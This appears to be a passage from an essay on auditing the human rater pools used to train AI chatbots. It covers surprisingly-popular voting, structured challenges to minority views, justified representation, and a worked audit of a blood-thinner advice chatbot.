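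Predicting the future may be harder. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tried the rule on football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. The rule did slightly better than other methods among people whose expertise they had tested. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, note that the original method suits a choice from a short list, which includes a choice between two chatbot answers.

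The rule works only if some people have evidence for the right answer and the others can roughly predict how the vote will split. The informed group also has to be large enough to change the vote noticeably. In the earlier case of three informed raters among 150, A gets 68.6% of the vote. If everyone predicts 70% for A, B wins because A falls 1.4 points short, a gap that could easily be chance. If everyone predicts 65%, A wins. The rule can therefore pick out the answer of a large informed minority, but not that of a single nurse who knows about rivaroxaban. Raters can also manipulate it by predicting a low vote for their favourite answer, although Prelec and colleagues describe a scoring system that rewards honest predictions.

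On a value judgment, a view may get more votes than raters predicted only because people misjudge one another. Suppose 30% of raters think a chatbot should discuss a patient's wish to stop treatment without urging her to continue, but raters predicted that only 15% would think so. The view is surprisingly popular, so it wins. If a noisy campaign had led raters to predict 40%, the view would have lost, even though its merits were the same.

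### Challenging the reasons

A view held by one person needs a test that doesn't depend on how many people agree with it. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest controlling who sees which views when people exchange their reasons. In an audit, the developer could show each rare view and its reason to several challengers without revealing who holds it or how many others agree. Each challenger would write a response before seeing anyone else's, and the person who holds the view would then reply.

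The nurse's claim about rivaroxaban would survive this in a narrower form. A challenger would ask for its source and which patients it covers, and the claim would then apply only to those on 15 mg twice a day. Another rater might say that a missed tablet hardly matters because the drug stays in the blood for days. That would fail as general advice because several newer blood thinners wear off within about a day, though it fairly describes warfarin, an older one. The aim is to decide which views have adequate support, as with the defensible interpretations in earthquake studies, and several may pass.

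The result depends heavily on the challengers. If all of them are hospital pharmacists, they may share a blind spot about what happens at home, so at least one challenger should have first-hand experience of the problem. People who write well also have an advantage. Arzberger and colleagues found that one worker had left out her approval of a passage because she thought it was obvious, and a challenger could mistake such an omission for a lack of reasons. An interviewer could help people explain themselves.

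Challenging a value judgment can show that it rests on a false belief or contradicts something else the person accepts, but often it can't settle the disagreement. A patient may accept a slightly higher risk of bleeding to avoid constant phone calls to a clinic, and a doctor may think this choice is unwise, even though they agree on every number. Challengers should record "this premise is false" separately from "I would weigh this differently". Only a false premise should count against the view, because otherwise the challengers' own values would decide which views survive.

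### Checking views against outcomes

Some views imply predictions that the developer can test. If a carer says that a certain phrase leads people to take a second tablet, researchers can show readers that phrase and an alternative, and count how many misunderstand each. A rater's good record on test questions is also a reason to take her dissent seriously.

Rare harms are difficult to rule out from patient records. If 300 patients follow some advice and none has a serious bleed, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. A carer who warns of a danger that affects one patient in 500 could easily be right even though the records contain no cases of it.

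For value judgments, the problem is choosing which outcome to measure. Suppose a stronger warning prevents five serious bleeds among 10,000 patients but frightens 40 into stopping the drug, which raises their risk of a stroke. Someone who counts only bleeds will call the warning a success. Counting strokes as well gives a fuller picture, but people can still disagree about how to weigh strokes against bleeds. And no health outcome could disprove the view that patients have a right to know a risk even when knowing doesn't improve their health.

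### Justified representation

Evidence can't settle some value judgments, and for those the case for counting supporters is stronger. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) defines a rule for doing this without letting the majority take every place. It considers n voters who each approve of some candidates and must fill k places. The rule, called justified representation, requires that if at least n/k voters all approve of the same candidate, at least one of those voters approves of a winner.

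Suppose 100 raters each approve of some proposed principles for a chatbot, and the developer has room for ten. Any ten raters who agree on a principle have a claim to representation. "Justified" refers to a group's size and cohesion, not to the quality of its reasons, so ten raters who share a false belief have a claim, but three raters don't, however good their evidence. The developer would need room for 100 principles to guarantee representation to a view held by 1% of the raters.

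The rule gives even large groups weak protection. *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2021) points out that the rule counts a group as represented as soon as one member is. If ten rural patients want advice for when the pharmacy is closed, and one of them also approves of a winning principle about politeness, the list can omit the pharmacy problem and still satisfy the rule. In an example from *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), two very popular opinions are enough to satisfy the rule for a list of seven, so the rule doesn't constrain the other five places.

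*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies the rule to ranking online comments, so that every large enough group with a shared preference gets one of the top places. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) used it to audit 12 sessions in which members of the public proposed questions for a panel of experts. Moderators had time for only some of the questions, and the researchers checked whose interests they had left out.

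De and colleagues treated each proposed question as a voter who prefers similar questions. They scored a list by finding the largest group of these voters that prefers some unasked question to everything on the list, then dividing the group's size by n/k. A list that scores below 1 satisfies justified representation, and lower scores are better.

| How the list was chosen | Range of scores | Sessions scoring above 1 |
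|---|---|---|
| Moderators | 0.74 to 2.23 | 6 of 12 |
| At random (average of 100 lists) | 1.08 to 1.46 | 12 of 12 |
| Written by a language model (average of 100 lists) | 0.55 to 1.05 | 3 of 12 |
| Best of the 100 lists written by the model | 0.28 to 0.58 | None |
| Best choice of participants' own questions | 0.24 to 0.53 | None |

In the worst session, participants proposed 293 questions and the moderators asked 11, so a group of 27 similar questions was large enough to warrant one of the 11. One of the unasked questions would have served a group of about 60 better than the moderators' list did. A different selection from the participants' own questions would have cut the largest such group to about seven.

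The audit estimated preferences from similarity of wording, and De and colleagues could not ask the original participants whether the estimates were right. The audit also ignored how important each question was. If one of the 293 questions had exposed a serious flaw in a proposal, the rule would not have protected that question.

A developer can use justified representation to divide some places in the rater pool among competing values, and reserve other places for factual views that hold up when challenged. That way, the size of a group doesn't determine the answer to a factual question, such as one about dosage, and raters don't need expert evidence to support a preference about tone.

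### A worked audit

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to answer questions about blood thinners. Its pool has 100 members of the public, 20 pharmacists, 20 patients and 10 carers who help patients take the drug. The audit team begins with the frame, which should include everyone in the country who takes blood thinners, supplies them or helps someone take them. The team notes that the company recruited online and in English, so it could not have reached people who lack internet access or can't read English.

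The team uses the four groups as strata because each has a different relation to the drug. Every rater explains two choices, which gives 300 reasons. Two coders sort the reasons, and the team calculates the unseen share and Chao1 for each group.

| Group | Reasons | Distinct views | Seen once | Seen twice | Unseen share | Estimated total, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 200 | 18 | 4 | 4 | 2% | 20 |
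| Pharmacists | 40 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5% | 11 |
| Patients | 40 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 20% | 24 |
| Carers | 20 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 40% | 28 |
| Whole pool | 300 | 40 | 15 | 9 | 5% | 52 |

The 5% for the whole pool is low largely because two-thirds of the reasons came from members of the public, who mostly repeated one another. Among carers, four in ten further reasons would probably express a view that no carer in the pool had mentioned. That figure is rough because it is based on only 20 reasons, but it shows that carers are the group to recruit from next.

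The coders then read a year of calls to a medicines helpline and find seven views that the pool lacks. Several come from people who use a pill organizer and can't tell which tablet they missed. Adding the 15 views that appeared only once in the pool gives the team 22 to examine. The raters also predicted how others would vote, and two answers were surprisingly popular. The team checks the reasons behind these answers rather than adopting them automatically, and finds that both are already on the list.

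Fourteen of the 22 views are factual. The team sends them to two pharmacists from outside the pool, a specialist nurse, a patient and a carer. Six views pass this review, including the exception for rivaroxaban and a carer's warning that someone with dementia may take another tablet after reading a reminder. Five fail, and three remain unresolved because nobody has good data. The other eight views are about values. Two of them depend on false beliefs about the drug, which leaves six views about values.

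To fill the gap among carers, the company recruits 30 more through home-care agencies and the helpline, and interviews some of them by phone in languages other than English. The carers have now given 80 reasons containing 32 views, of which ten appear once and eight appear twice. The unseen share for carers falls from 40% to about 12%. Chao1 rises from 28 to 38, which is consistent with the first figure being a lower limit.

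The company also changes how the pool's judgments affect the model. Experts write new candidate answers that include the six surviving facts. The company disqualifies any answer in which two pharmacists confirm a dosing error. The chatbot must ask which drug and dose a person takes before it says anything about a second tablet.

For the value judgments, the 60 patients and carers fill six places in the company's guidelines. Under justified representation, any ten who agree have a claim to a place, and four of the six remaining views get one. Three carers hold one of the two views left out, that the chatbot shouldn't press people in their last weeks of life to keep taking the drug. Three is too few for a claim, but nothing in the audit counts against the view, so the team plans to ask hospice patients and staff about it.

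Finally, the company publishes a record of the audit, since Fazelpour and Fleisher treat documenting disagreement as part of the work. The record includes the groups the company could not reach, both coders' estimates, and who chose and paid the challengers. It describes views but not the people who hold them, because a detailed profile could identify one of the few carers. Each omitted view has an entry with the number of supporters, the reason for omitting it, and the evidence that would reopen the question. The entry on the last weeks of life records three supporters, no known false premise, and a date for the hospice interviews.
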